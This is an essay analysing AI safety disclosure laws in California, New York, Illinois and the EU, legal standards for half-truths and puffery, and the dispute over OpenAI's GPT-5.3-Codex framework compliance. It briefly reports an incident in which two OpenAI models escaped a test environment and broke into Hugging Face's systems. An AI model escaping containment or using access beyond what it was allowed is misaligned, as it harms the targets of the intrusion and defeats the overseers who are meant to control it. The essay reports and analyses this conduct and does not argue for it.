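SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire outside auditors and allowed the attorney general to request unredacted copies of their safety records. A developer whose model caused serious harm could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

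The last round of amendments in September 2025 weakened SB 53, which the committee describes as a response to opponents' concerns. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030. They also decided that assessments of models used only inside a company would go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead of to the public.

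The loss of the audits probably matters more than the smaller fine, because a $10 million penalty would not deter a company much if nobody outside it could discover that a statement was misleading. The exception is easier to defend. Safety testing involves much uncertainty, and without the exception, a developer that tested carefully and reported honestly could be punished because later researchers found a better method.

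Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, still objected to the amended bill. They argued that a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" was excessive, and they wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. Their objection has some merit for late or incomplete documents but much less for misleading statements, because the law covers only material ones and excuses reasonable mistakes.

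Anthropic supported the bill, pointing out that it already published the kinds of documents the bill would require. It argued that without a legal duty, competition would tempt companies to disclose less as their models became more powerful. The expert group whose report inspired the bill had a similar worry, and compared AI companies' knowledge of their own models to tobacco companies' concealed knowledge that smoking causes cancer.

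Audits may be returning to California in another form. In February 2026, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, predicted that lawmakers could bring them back under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Newsom acted sooner, signing two bills in September. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with rules on their independence.

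### Redactions and records

A developer may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 where "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

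The business groups objected to having to justify redactions at all, but the duty at least lets readers see that something is missing and judge whether the explanation makes sense. It also preserves evidence, since the unredacted original should still exist if someone later accuses the developer of using a redaction to hide a bad result.

However, the rule applies only to information that a developer removes from a document, not to information it never included. In the nerve-agent example, a developer that blacked out a table row for the 100 attempts in other languages would have to explain the gap and keep the original row. If it had left those attempts out of its summary from the start, it would not have to explain anything or keep the test logs under this rule. The omission might still make the summary misleading or too incomplete to comply with the law, but the attorney general would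 first have to find out about it, which makes regulators' other powers to obtain records important.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally tougher than California's law. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. Its fines started at $10 million and rose to $30 million for later violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the fines down before signing the bill that December, and reportedly wanted a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

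The legislature made the agreed changes in a 2026 amendment. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and adopted California's revenue threshold. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, does not ban the release of dangerous models.

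The amendment weakened most of the Act but had a mixed effect on the rules about misleading statements. The original version forbade developers to "knowingly" make false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the Act, according to the National Law Review. New York has replaced that rule with California's two bans and their exception. Prosecutors no longer need to prove knowledge, and the bans also cover blog posts and interviews. But the new text doesn't mention omissions, so if a developer leaves something out, the attorney general must show that the omission made a statement misleading.

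New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the system. The office can make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), which under the Act may include additional requirements to report or publish safety information. The office could perhaps use this power to require the testing details that California lets developers leave out of their summaries, though a developer might challenge such a rule as going beyond the Act.

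### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, has the same bans, exception and rule on redactions as California's law, and the same scale of fines as New York's. Its main addition is an annual audit. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor in which it has no financial interest, and give the auditor access to the unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer can't make payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

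New York originally passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Much of the technology industry lobbied against the Illinois bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

The Act requires an audit of compliance with the whole section on frameworks, which includes the ban on misleading statements. On a plain reading, the auditor has to consider whether the developer misled anyone about catastrophic risk as well as whether it followed its procedures. An auditor who compared a system card with the unredacted results could catch a half-truth that no outside reader would notice. But the audit report only has to state whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe material deviations, so a cautious auditor might say little about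 wording.

Developers must also provide their risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format, which the Act describes as a way to make claims easier to verify. This would help researchers compare many reports at once, but a computer can't check a summary against results that the developer hasn't released.

Illinois's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk has no separate start date, so it should apply from 2027. The ban on misleading statements about following the framework will have little effect until developers must have one.

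The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities law because the state makes companies disclose information and lets the public judge their models, instead of deciding itself which ones are good or bad. But all three state laws are weaker than securities law in who can enforce them. Investors can often sue a company that misleads them, while New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their Acts, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

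### The European Union

The EU AI Act penalizes misleading statements to the authorities. Under Article 101, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model for intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power since August 2, 2026. Article 99 covers companies that give such information to national authorities, or to the bodies that certify AI products, in reply to a request. The maximum there is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher, except that small companies face the lower of the two.

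These fines can be much larger than those in the American laws. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could in theory be fined €600 million for misleading the Commission. The word "incomplete" also makes a case easier to prove. If the Commission asks for all results on nerve agents and the developer sends only those in English, the Commission can show that the answer was incomplete without arguing about what a reader would have concluded.

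But these provisions don't apply to a misleading blog post. A developer could give the Commission a complete and accurate account, publish a flattering summary of it, and face no penalty under either article, although other EU laws might apply to the summary.

| Law | Statements it covers | State of mind | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Any statement about catastrophic risk or its management; for large developers, also about following their framework | No knowledge needed; exception if honest and reasonable | Attorney general | $1 million per violation, large developers only | January 1, 2026 |
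| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same as California | Same as California | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
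| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Information that providers of general-purpose models give the Commission | Intent or negligence | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Replies to national authorities and certifying bodies | None required, but intent or negligence affects the fine | National authorities | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover | August 2, 2025 |

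### Attempts to change or displace the state laws

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, after lobbying against it the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. The request came a month after the Hugging Face incident and ten days before the end of the legislative session. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told the reporter that such rules could protect OpenAI by raising costs for smaller competitors, but might also be necessary. The proposals covered how developers work and would have given regulators more facts to compare with a company's claims, but they didn't include a higher penalty for misleading statements or a right for anyone else to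 sue.

The greater threat to these laws comes from the federal government. Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one (preemption), but two attempts to do this for AI had failed by the spring of 2026. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation, though an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. In March 2026, the White House released a policy framework calling for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would replace state rules (Hayden 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*). Wiener called it "outrageous" to tell states not to act while doing nothing at the federal level.

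The companies' position has been less consistent. In June, OpenAI published a plan for what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). But in late September, executives of leading AI companies met Trump and endorsed an approach that relied more on self-regulation than government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Congress has not passed either version.

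Meanwhile, the states' AI laws have become more similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and elsewhere. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, says the California, New York and Illinois laws appear to be deliberately coordinated. Identical wording makes it easier for developers to comply in all three states and would make it easier for Congress to copy the bans into a national law.

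Illinois's provision for federal standards could weaken its ban on misleading statements. If a developer chooses to follow a federal standard that the state has approved, Illinois will treat the developer as complying with the Act to the extent that it meets that standard. The state can approve only a standard with equivalent rules on incident reporting, risk assessment and audits, but the standard doesn't have to forbid misleading statements. A developer might argue that following such a standard frees it from the Illinois ban. New York's equivalent provision avoids this problem because it covers only the reporting of safety incidents.

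If Congress overrides the state laws, the effect on their prohibitions against misleading statements will depend on the statute's wording. A broad ban on state rules about AI safety would probably end all three. General laws against deceptive business practices would be more likely to survive because they apply to companies of every kind.

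## When is a literally true statement deceptive in law?

The three state laws do not define "misleading", so judges will probably look to older laws, which differ on whether a true statement can be deceptive. A witness who misleads a court with a true answer usually commits no crime, but a company that misleads its customers with a true statement can break the law. Much of the difference depends on whether the audience can ask questions.

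### Under oath

Samuel Bronston owned a film company that ran into debt. At a bankruptcy hearing in 1966, a lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and Bronston said no. The lawyer then asked if he had ever had any. Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was true, but Bronston had also kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and had written checks on it for more than $180,000. The lawyer moved on to another question.

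In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed Bronston's perjury conviction. The perjury statute applies to witnesses who state something they don't believe to be true, and Bronston believed what he said. The justices accepted that he may have meant to mislead the lawyer, but held that this did not make his answer perjury. It was the lawyer's job to ask the follow-up question that would have exposed the evasion. The justices also worried that honest witnesses, who often misunderstand questions under pressure, might be afraid to testify if a jury could convict them for what their answers seemed to imply.

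Literal truth has limits even as a defence to perjury. The trial judge had given the example of someone who enters a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times, answers "five". The judge called this answer technically true, but the justices doubted that, because whether an answer is true depends on the question being answered.

In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a law against making "false" statements to influence the federal agency that insures bank deposits does not cover statements that are misleading but true. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. After the bank failed, he disputed the agency's bill and said he had borrowed $110,000, the size of the first loan. The government itself had agreed that a surgeon who says "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" may be making a true but misleading statement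 if 99 of the patients died.

The justices sent Thompson's case back to the appeals court to consider whether his statements were false in context. Justice Samuel Alito gave the example of a girl who eats all 12 cookies on a plate and, when her mother asks if she ate them all, says "I ate three." He considers this answer false because in context it means that she ate only three.

The justices also pointed out that Congress often writes "false or misleading" when it wants a law to cover both. SB 53 uses both words, so the same reasoning implies that it covers misleading statements as well as false ones.

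### Readers who can't ask questions

In a footnote to its Bronston decision, the U.S. Supreme Court explained why fraud law is stricter than perjury law about true statements. It quoted a criminal law commentary, according to which in fraud "the actor himself generally selects and arranges the representations". In a courtroom, by contrast, the lawyers and the judge largely control which subjects come up.

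A developer publishing a system card is in the same position as a seller, because it chooses which tests to run, which results to report and how to order them. Readers can't cross-examine the developer. A journalist can send questions, but the company usually doesn't have to answer them.

The common law has long treated half-truths as a form of misrepresentation. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated a classic example, in which a seller tells a buyer that there may be two new roads near a property but doesn't mention a third that might run through the middle of it. The seller might have been free to say nothing about roads, but once he raised the subject, he had to say enough to avoid misleading the buyer. To win damages for fraud, the buyer would usually also have to prove that the seller knew the statement was misleading, and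 that the buyer relied on it and lost money as a result.

### Is misleading better than lying?

An old ethical question about how lying differs from misleading underlies these legal rules. *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (Saul, 2021) defines a lie as a statement the speaker knows is false and makes in order to deceive. A deliberately misleading statement is true, but the speaker uses it to give the audience a false belief.

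Philosophers often discuss the case of a dying woman who asks her doctor how her son is. The doctor saw him in good health the day before but has since learned that he died. The doctor could lie by saying "He's fine", or mislead her by saying "I saw him yesterday and he was fine." Many people feel the second answer is morally better.

Jennifer Saul disagrees, arguing in *Just go ahead and lie* (2012) that, all else being equal, misleading someone is no better than lying to them, except in certain very special contexts. Whether lying or misleading, the doctor wants the woman to believe something false and chooses words to make her believe it.

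Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, replies that lying deserves stronger condemnation than misleading because the two damage a speaker's credibility in different ways. A careful listener can still learn something from people who mislead, since what they literally assert may be reliable, but cannot rely even on a liar's literal words. Berstler, in *What's the Good of Language?*, adds that lying is unfair in a way that misleading is not. Language works because people generally follow a convention of saying what is true. A liar breaks this convention while benefiting from other people following it, whereas someone who only misleads still follows it.

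According to an abstract on the Diversity Reading List, the article *Better lie!* argues that misleading someone is usually worse than lying because it exploits a greater trust. A liar needs the listener only to accept what he asserts, but a misleading speaker also needs the listener to work out what he seems to mean, and so takes advantage of the listener's effort to cooperate.

Webber's argument is strongest when listeners can ask another question, as the lawyer could have asked Bronston. Bronston's literal words were reliable, so a precise question would probably have produced either the truth or a provable lie. The argument is weaker for a system card, because readers have to infer what the developer meant and may be unable to check. A developer whose every sentence is accurate is still more useful to readers than one that invents figures, which is a reason to punish invented figures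 more heavily but not to excuse half-truths.

### Silence and half-truths

The main American rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5(b), forbids false statements about material facts in connection with buying or selling securities. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission makes the speaker's statements misleading. The issue in Macquarie was whether a company could break this rule by saying nothing.

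Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016, a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% limit on sulphur in ships' fuel from 2020, which threatened demand for the oil. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018, it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its share price fell about 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, sued, arguing that another regulation had required Macquarie to disclose trends of this kind.

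The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a "pure omission", meaning silence that has no particular significance in the circumstances. This applies even if another rule required the company to speak. The investor has to identify a statement that the missing fact made misleading. In the Court's example, a child who eats a whole cake and doesn't tell his parents has made a pure omission, while one who tells them he had dessert has made a misleading statement.

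Under this rule, a developer that publishes nothing about its tests in other languages may face less legal risk than one that publishes only its English results, which may discourage disclosure. But a 200-page system card contains hundreds of statements, and many omitted facts will bear on at least one of them. The justices didn't decide how closely the omitted fact and the statement must be connected, because they declined to define when a statement becomes a half-truth.

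The Securities and Exchange Commission can still act against a company that stays silent about information the agency's rules require. Section 11 of the Securities Act also lets investors sue over required facts missing from a registration statement, such as Anthropic's S-1. Investors suing under Rule 10b-5(b) must also prove scienter, so an honest but careless half-truth generally isn't enough.

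### The overall impression

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal consumer protection agency. Under its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material to their choices about a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that the statement actually fooled anyone.

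The FTC judges an advertisement by the overall impression it makes. A true sentence in the small print may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. If reasonable consumers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is responsible for the false meaning, even if only a significant minority of them would take it that way. Companies aren't responsible for foolish readings, such as the FTC's example of a customer who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

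The FTC also considers the audience, judging an advertisement for doctors by what doctors know and one for children by how children would understand it. A sentence that is fair in a system card for specialists could therefore be deceptive in a launch post for the public, even if the card gives the full results on page 180.

The D.C. Circuit's *POM Wonderful, LLC, et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) shows how the FTC applies these rules to selective emphasis. POM, which sells pomegranate juice, sponsored more than a hundred medical studies. In one of them, ten patients with narrowed neck arteries drank the juice for a year, and a measure of their arterial plaque fell by up to 30%. Two larger studies, with 73 and 289 people, then found no statistically significant effect on the same measure. POM went on advertising the 30% figure for years without mentioning the larger studies.

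POM was just as selective within a single study. Researchers used two questionnaires to test whether the juice helped men with erectile dysfunction. A well-tested set of 15 questions showed nothing close to a significant benefit, while a single unvalidated question came just short of statistical significance. POM's press release described both questionnaires but gave results only for the single question. A developer would do much the same if it named all its safety tests in a launch post but reported only the flattering scores.

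The FTC found that 36 of POM's advertisements and promotional items made false or misleading claims. POM had called some studies "preliminary" or their results "promising", but the FTC decided that such words didn't change the overall impression, though a clear statement that the evidence was inconclusive might have changed it. The appeals court upheld the finding that POM had deceived consumers but reduced the amount of evidence POM would need for future disease claims.

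### "Tests prove"

According to the FTC's (1984) policy statement on substantiation, an objective claim about a product also implies that the company has a reasonable basis for it. A claim without that basis is deceptive, because customers would trust it less if they knew the basis was missing.

A company that cites proof in its advertising, with a phrase such as "tests prove" or "studies show", is held to a higher standard and must have at least the proof it advertises. *Dietary Supplements*, an FTC guide for advertisers, gives the example of a company claiming that "university studies prove" a mineral supplement improves athletic performance, which means the company needs university studies. If the claim is less specific, such as "medically proven", the D.C. Circuit explained in the POM case that the company needs evidence that would satisfy scientists in the field.

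This standard would be harder to apply to AI. Medical experts testified that a claim about preventing disease needs a randomised trial, but specialists in AI evaluation have no comparable agreement on how much testing would prove that a model resists dangerous requests. When a developer writes "extensive testing shows", it is therefore unclear what kind of proof it is promising, and the FTC would have to rely on expert witnesses who might disagree.

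The timing of the evidence is easier to judge. A company must have its evidence before it makes the claim. If a developer announces on launch day that tests show its model is safe, but finishes the tests a month later, it has broken the rule even if the results are good. Later evidence doesn't undo the violation, though the FTC may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case.

### Lawsuits between competitors

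Under the Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and false advertising, a company can sue a competitor whose advertising harms its business. Courts generally presume that a literally false advertisement deceived customers. But if the advertisement is literally true and implies something false, the company suing usually has to prove how customers understood it, normally with a survey showing that a substantial part of the audience took away the false message.

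Some courts treat an advertisement as literally false if its words have only one possible meaning in context and that meaning is false. Alito's reasoning about the cookies is similar. Some courts also presume deception when the advertiser deliberately tried to mislead. If an advertiser claims that "tests prove" something, a competitor can establish literal falsity by showing that the tests don't prove it.

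The FTC often doesn't need a survey to decide what an advertisement implies. Courts defer to its reading because judging advertisements is part of its expertise. They have less reason to defer to a competitor, which may just want to stop a successful campaign.

Rival AI developers could be effective critics under this law because their own testers can test a public model. But the law covers only commercial advertising and promotion. That clearly includes an advertisement for a model and probably includes most launch posts. A developer could argue, however, that its system card is a technical document rather than promotion.

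### One sentence under every test

The choice of law matters a great deal in the hypothetical bomb-making test described earlier, in which the model gave usable instructions in 4 of 400 attempts in English and 36 of 100 in other languages. Suppose the developer's system card contains only this sentence about the results: "In 400 attempts in English, the model gave usable instructions only 4 times."

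Suppose also that the developer's shares are publicly traded, that it repeats the sentence in a launch post aimed at schools, and that the people who wrote it knew about the other 100 attempts.

| Law | Likely result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perjury, if an executive repeats the sentence under oath | No violation | The sentence is true, and the questioner can ask about other languages |
| A law against "false" statements only, as in Thompson | Probably no violation | The sentence is true, unless the question it answers makes it false in context |
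| Common-law fraud | Half-truth | A school could win damages if it relied on the sentence and lost money |
| Rule 10b-5(b) | Half-truth | Investors could sue if the missing results were material to them and the sentence was connected with trading in the shares |
| FTC deception standard | Probably deceptive | Many reasonable schools would take 1% as a guide to the model's general behaviour |
| FTC substantiation standard | Probably a violation | The developer has evidence for the English figure, but its own tests contradict the wider claim it implies |
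| Lanham Act | Depends on the evidence | A competitor would probably need a survey of how schools understood the sentence |

The developer's best defence is that it qualified the figure with the phrase "in English". That phrase is more informative than POM's "promising", and it might prompt an AI specialist to ask about other languages. A school administrator probably wouldn't ask, and even the specialist couldn't learn from the sentence that the model had failed 36 times in 100.

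The developer could fix the problem by adding "and 36 of 100 attempts in other languages". It could also delete the sentence and publish nothing about bomb-making. Under Rule 10b-5(b), that silence would probably be lawful unless it made some other statement in the card misleading. SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to publish the results either, since the law doesn't cover ordinary bombs.

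## When is a claim too vague or ambiguous to enforce?

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law and that the wording of the rule at issue, which OpenAI had written itself, was ambiguous. Developers can escape their commitments by drafting them badly if ambiguity always works as a defence, but they have a reason to stop making detailed commitments if it never does.

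### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment" of models with "High" ability in cybersecurity. "High" ability roughly means that a model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or automate the discovery and use of security flaws. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

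That entry does not list autonomy as a condition. But in the next column, which describes the risk, OpenAI wrote that a model able to get around its controls would be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A note in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 5, 2026) says the company had "recently realized" that its wording was "ambiguous". Readers could think that every High model needed the misalignment safeguards, but OpenAI had meant only High models that also had long-range autonomy. It promised to make this clearer in future versions.

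The Midas Project argued that the safeguards were required and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). SB 53 makes a large developer's framework binding, so breaking a commitment in it would also break the law. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that OpenAI seemed to be calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it hadn't followed them. Calvin had read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

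The text gives some support to both readings. The Midas Project's reading fits the entry, which has no autonomy condition, even though OpenAI did put a condition on the entry just above it, limiting safeguards against misuse to external deployment. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a lack of autonomous ability as one of the claims it can use to show that a misaligned model would be safe. OpenAI would have little need for that claim if the safeguards applied only to autonomous models. However, a separate table on long-range autonomy supports that narrower reading. It lists a safeguards report on misalignment as a "potential response" when a model is also High in any category. For cybersecurity, that entry would add little if every High model already needed such safeguards.

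An outside reader noticed the ambiguity before there was any dispute over it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, lists misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cybersecurity ability, but adds "probably" and calls the resulting interpretation "confusing". Its author was a harsh critic of OpenAI, so this hedging is good evidence that the ambiguity was real. OpenAI then had ten months to fix the wording before it mattered.

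### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

Even on OpenAI's reading, the safeguards were unnecessary only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on proxy tests, such as TerminalBench, and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

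The evidence in OpenAI's card is mixed. The model succeeded at least once in 80% of simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI took this result as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks for tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

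OpenAI also handled uncertainty about cybersecurity and long-range autonomy in opposite ways. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability. For long-range autonomy, it wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" of the ability and left out the safeguards. A developer can defend either policy, but a cautious reader would expect the same policy for both abilities, especially where the tests are weakest.

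OpenAI monitored how its employees used the model, but not in real time, and it acknowledged that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use. The company therefore can't easily argue that it met even the stricter version of the rule. An accuser would still have to show that the internal use was "large-scale", a term with no numerical threshold.

### What followed

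The California attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny any investigation, and no finding has become public. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors OpenAI's commitments to its charitable mission, still said only that "some have claimed" a violation.

The group also found that OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, although OpenAI had committed to reviewing it at least once a year. The promised clarification was therefore still missing seven months after the dispute.

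In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under SB 53. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The new document doesn't contain the disputed rule. It commits OpenAI to "appropriate safety mitigations", describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as "exploratory", and covers internal use only "in some cases". An accusation like the Midas Project's would be much harder to prove under this document, though a court judging the February release would have to consider which document was binding at the time.

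The argument over wording resumed in July, after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said one of the models "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). GPT-5.3-Codex was not one of the two models, so the incident doesn't settle the February dispute.

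Several experts thought the models had also reached the framework's higher "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. One way to reach this level is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. Johnston believed the models met the definition on a plain reading but acknowledged that this phrase left room for dispute. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about it.

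Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework. On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model. Not For Private Gain objected that the company had planned to update the framework before any model reached that level. But OpenAI wrote in 2025 that "we expect to" do so, and a company hasn't clearly broken a promise when it fails to do what it expected.

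### Puffery

A phrase is ambiguous if it has more than one possible meaning, as in OpenAI's rule about misalignment safeguards. It is vague if it has no clear boundary, as in "appropriate safety mitigations". A court can choose between the meanings of an ambiguous phrase, but a vague one may give it no clear standard to apply to the facts.

American courts dismiss many lawsuits over vague corporate praise, which they call puffery, on the theory that no reasonable person relies on it. In *In re Ford Motor Co. Securities Litigation* (2004), investors sued after defective Firestone tyres on Ford's vehicles led to fatal accidents. Ford had called itself a worldwide leader in automotive safety. The federal appeals court treated such statements as puffery or otherwise immaterial, noting that all public companies praise their products and objectives.

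General assurances about compliance often fail for the same reason. The health insurer Cigna told investors it had policies and procedures for following the law, and its code of ethics stressed integrity. Investors sued after regulators punished the company for serious failures in its Medicare business. In *Singh v. Cigna Corp.* (2019), another appeals court ruled against the investors because the statements were too generic to rely on. By that standard, "we take safety seriously" is almost certainly puffery, and "we have strict controls" may well be.

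A slogan can become enforceable when a company attaches factual claims to it. Massey Energy, a coal company, told investors that it put safety first and published accident rates to support the claim. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, investors alleged that the rates were false. A federal court in West Virginia allowed their case to proceed in 2012, finding that the company's safety statements could be more than puffery. The court in *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000) held that "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own but became a factual claim in advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and dough. Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut had not shown that the claim affected what customers bought.

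These cases suggest that a developer's adjectives are least open to lawsuits when they appear without specifics. OpenAI's description of Astra as "better aligned" is loose, but the company published it with a figure for serious misbehaviour, which a court could use to interpret the phrase. If courts looked only at a claim's precision, they would create a bad incentive, because a company could lower its legal risk by deleting its numbers.

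The theory behind puffery, that customers discount boasting, also fits safety reports less well than advertisements for pizza. Customers can taste a pizza, but readers can't test a claim that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a biological attack, and they may reasonably assume that a technical document contains technical judgments. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes this phrase as almost meaningless, since any safeguard should sufficiently reduce the risk. A court could still ask whether the company had carried out the assessment that the phrase implies.

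### "We believe"

Developers often present their safety conclusions as opinions. The leading American case on misleading opinions is *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused the company of taking illegal payments from drug manufacturers, and investors sued.

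The U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still lead to liability if the speaker doesn't believe it, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if it is misleading because the speaker left out facts about its basis. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never consulted a lawyer. Investors would expect such a statement to rest on some proper inquiry.

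Suppose a developer writes: "We believe the model does not reach the High threshold." The table shows how each kind of liability could arise.

| What is wrong with the opinion | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The company doesn't hold it | The executives who approved the sentence had privately concluded that the model reached High |
| It contains a false fact | The company adds "because it failed every simulated attack", but the model succeeded in several |
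| It omits facts about its basis | The company never ran the tests its framework prescribes, or ignored an outside tester who found that the model reached High |

Leaving out one bad result wouldn't be enough to make an opinion misleading. The justices recognised that people form opinions by weighing conflicting evidence, and didn't require companies to disclose every fact on the other side. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit over Sanofi's optimism about a new drug, although the company hadn't revealed that regulators were worried about the design of its trials. The court reasoned that the investors were sophisticated enough to know that companies and regulators discuss such problems, and that the optimism didn't conflict with the undisclosed concerns.

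Many readers of a system card don't know how developers run evaluations, so a court might expect more explanation from a developer than from Sanofi. The outcome would also depend on which law applies. Omnicare concerned registration statements, so it applies directly to opinions in Anthropic's S-1 but not to a case under SB 53. But SB 53's exception for honest and reasonable statements raises similar questions, since a company can hardly form a reasonable belief about a model it hasn't properly tested.

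OpenAI would have a good answer to a claim that it hid the basis for its opinion in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, because it disclosed that its tests for long-range autonomy were only proxies and that it lacked robust ones. That disclosure gave the Midas Project much of its argument, but it also makes the opinion harder to attack as misleading. If OpenAI had written only that "extensive testing" showed no long-range autonomy, it would have faced fewer immediate questions but more legal risk. The disclosure doesn't answer the separate charge that OpenAI failed to follow the framework.

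### What the company believed at the time

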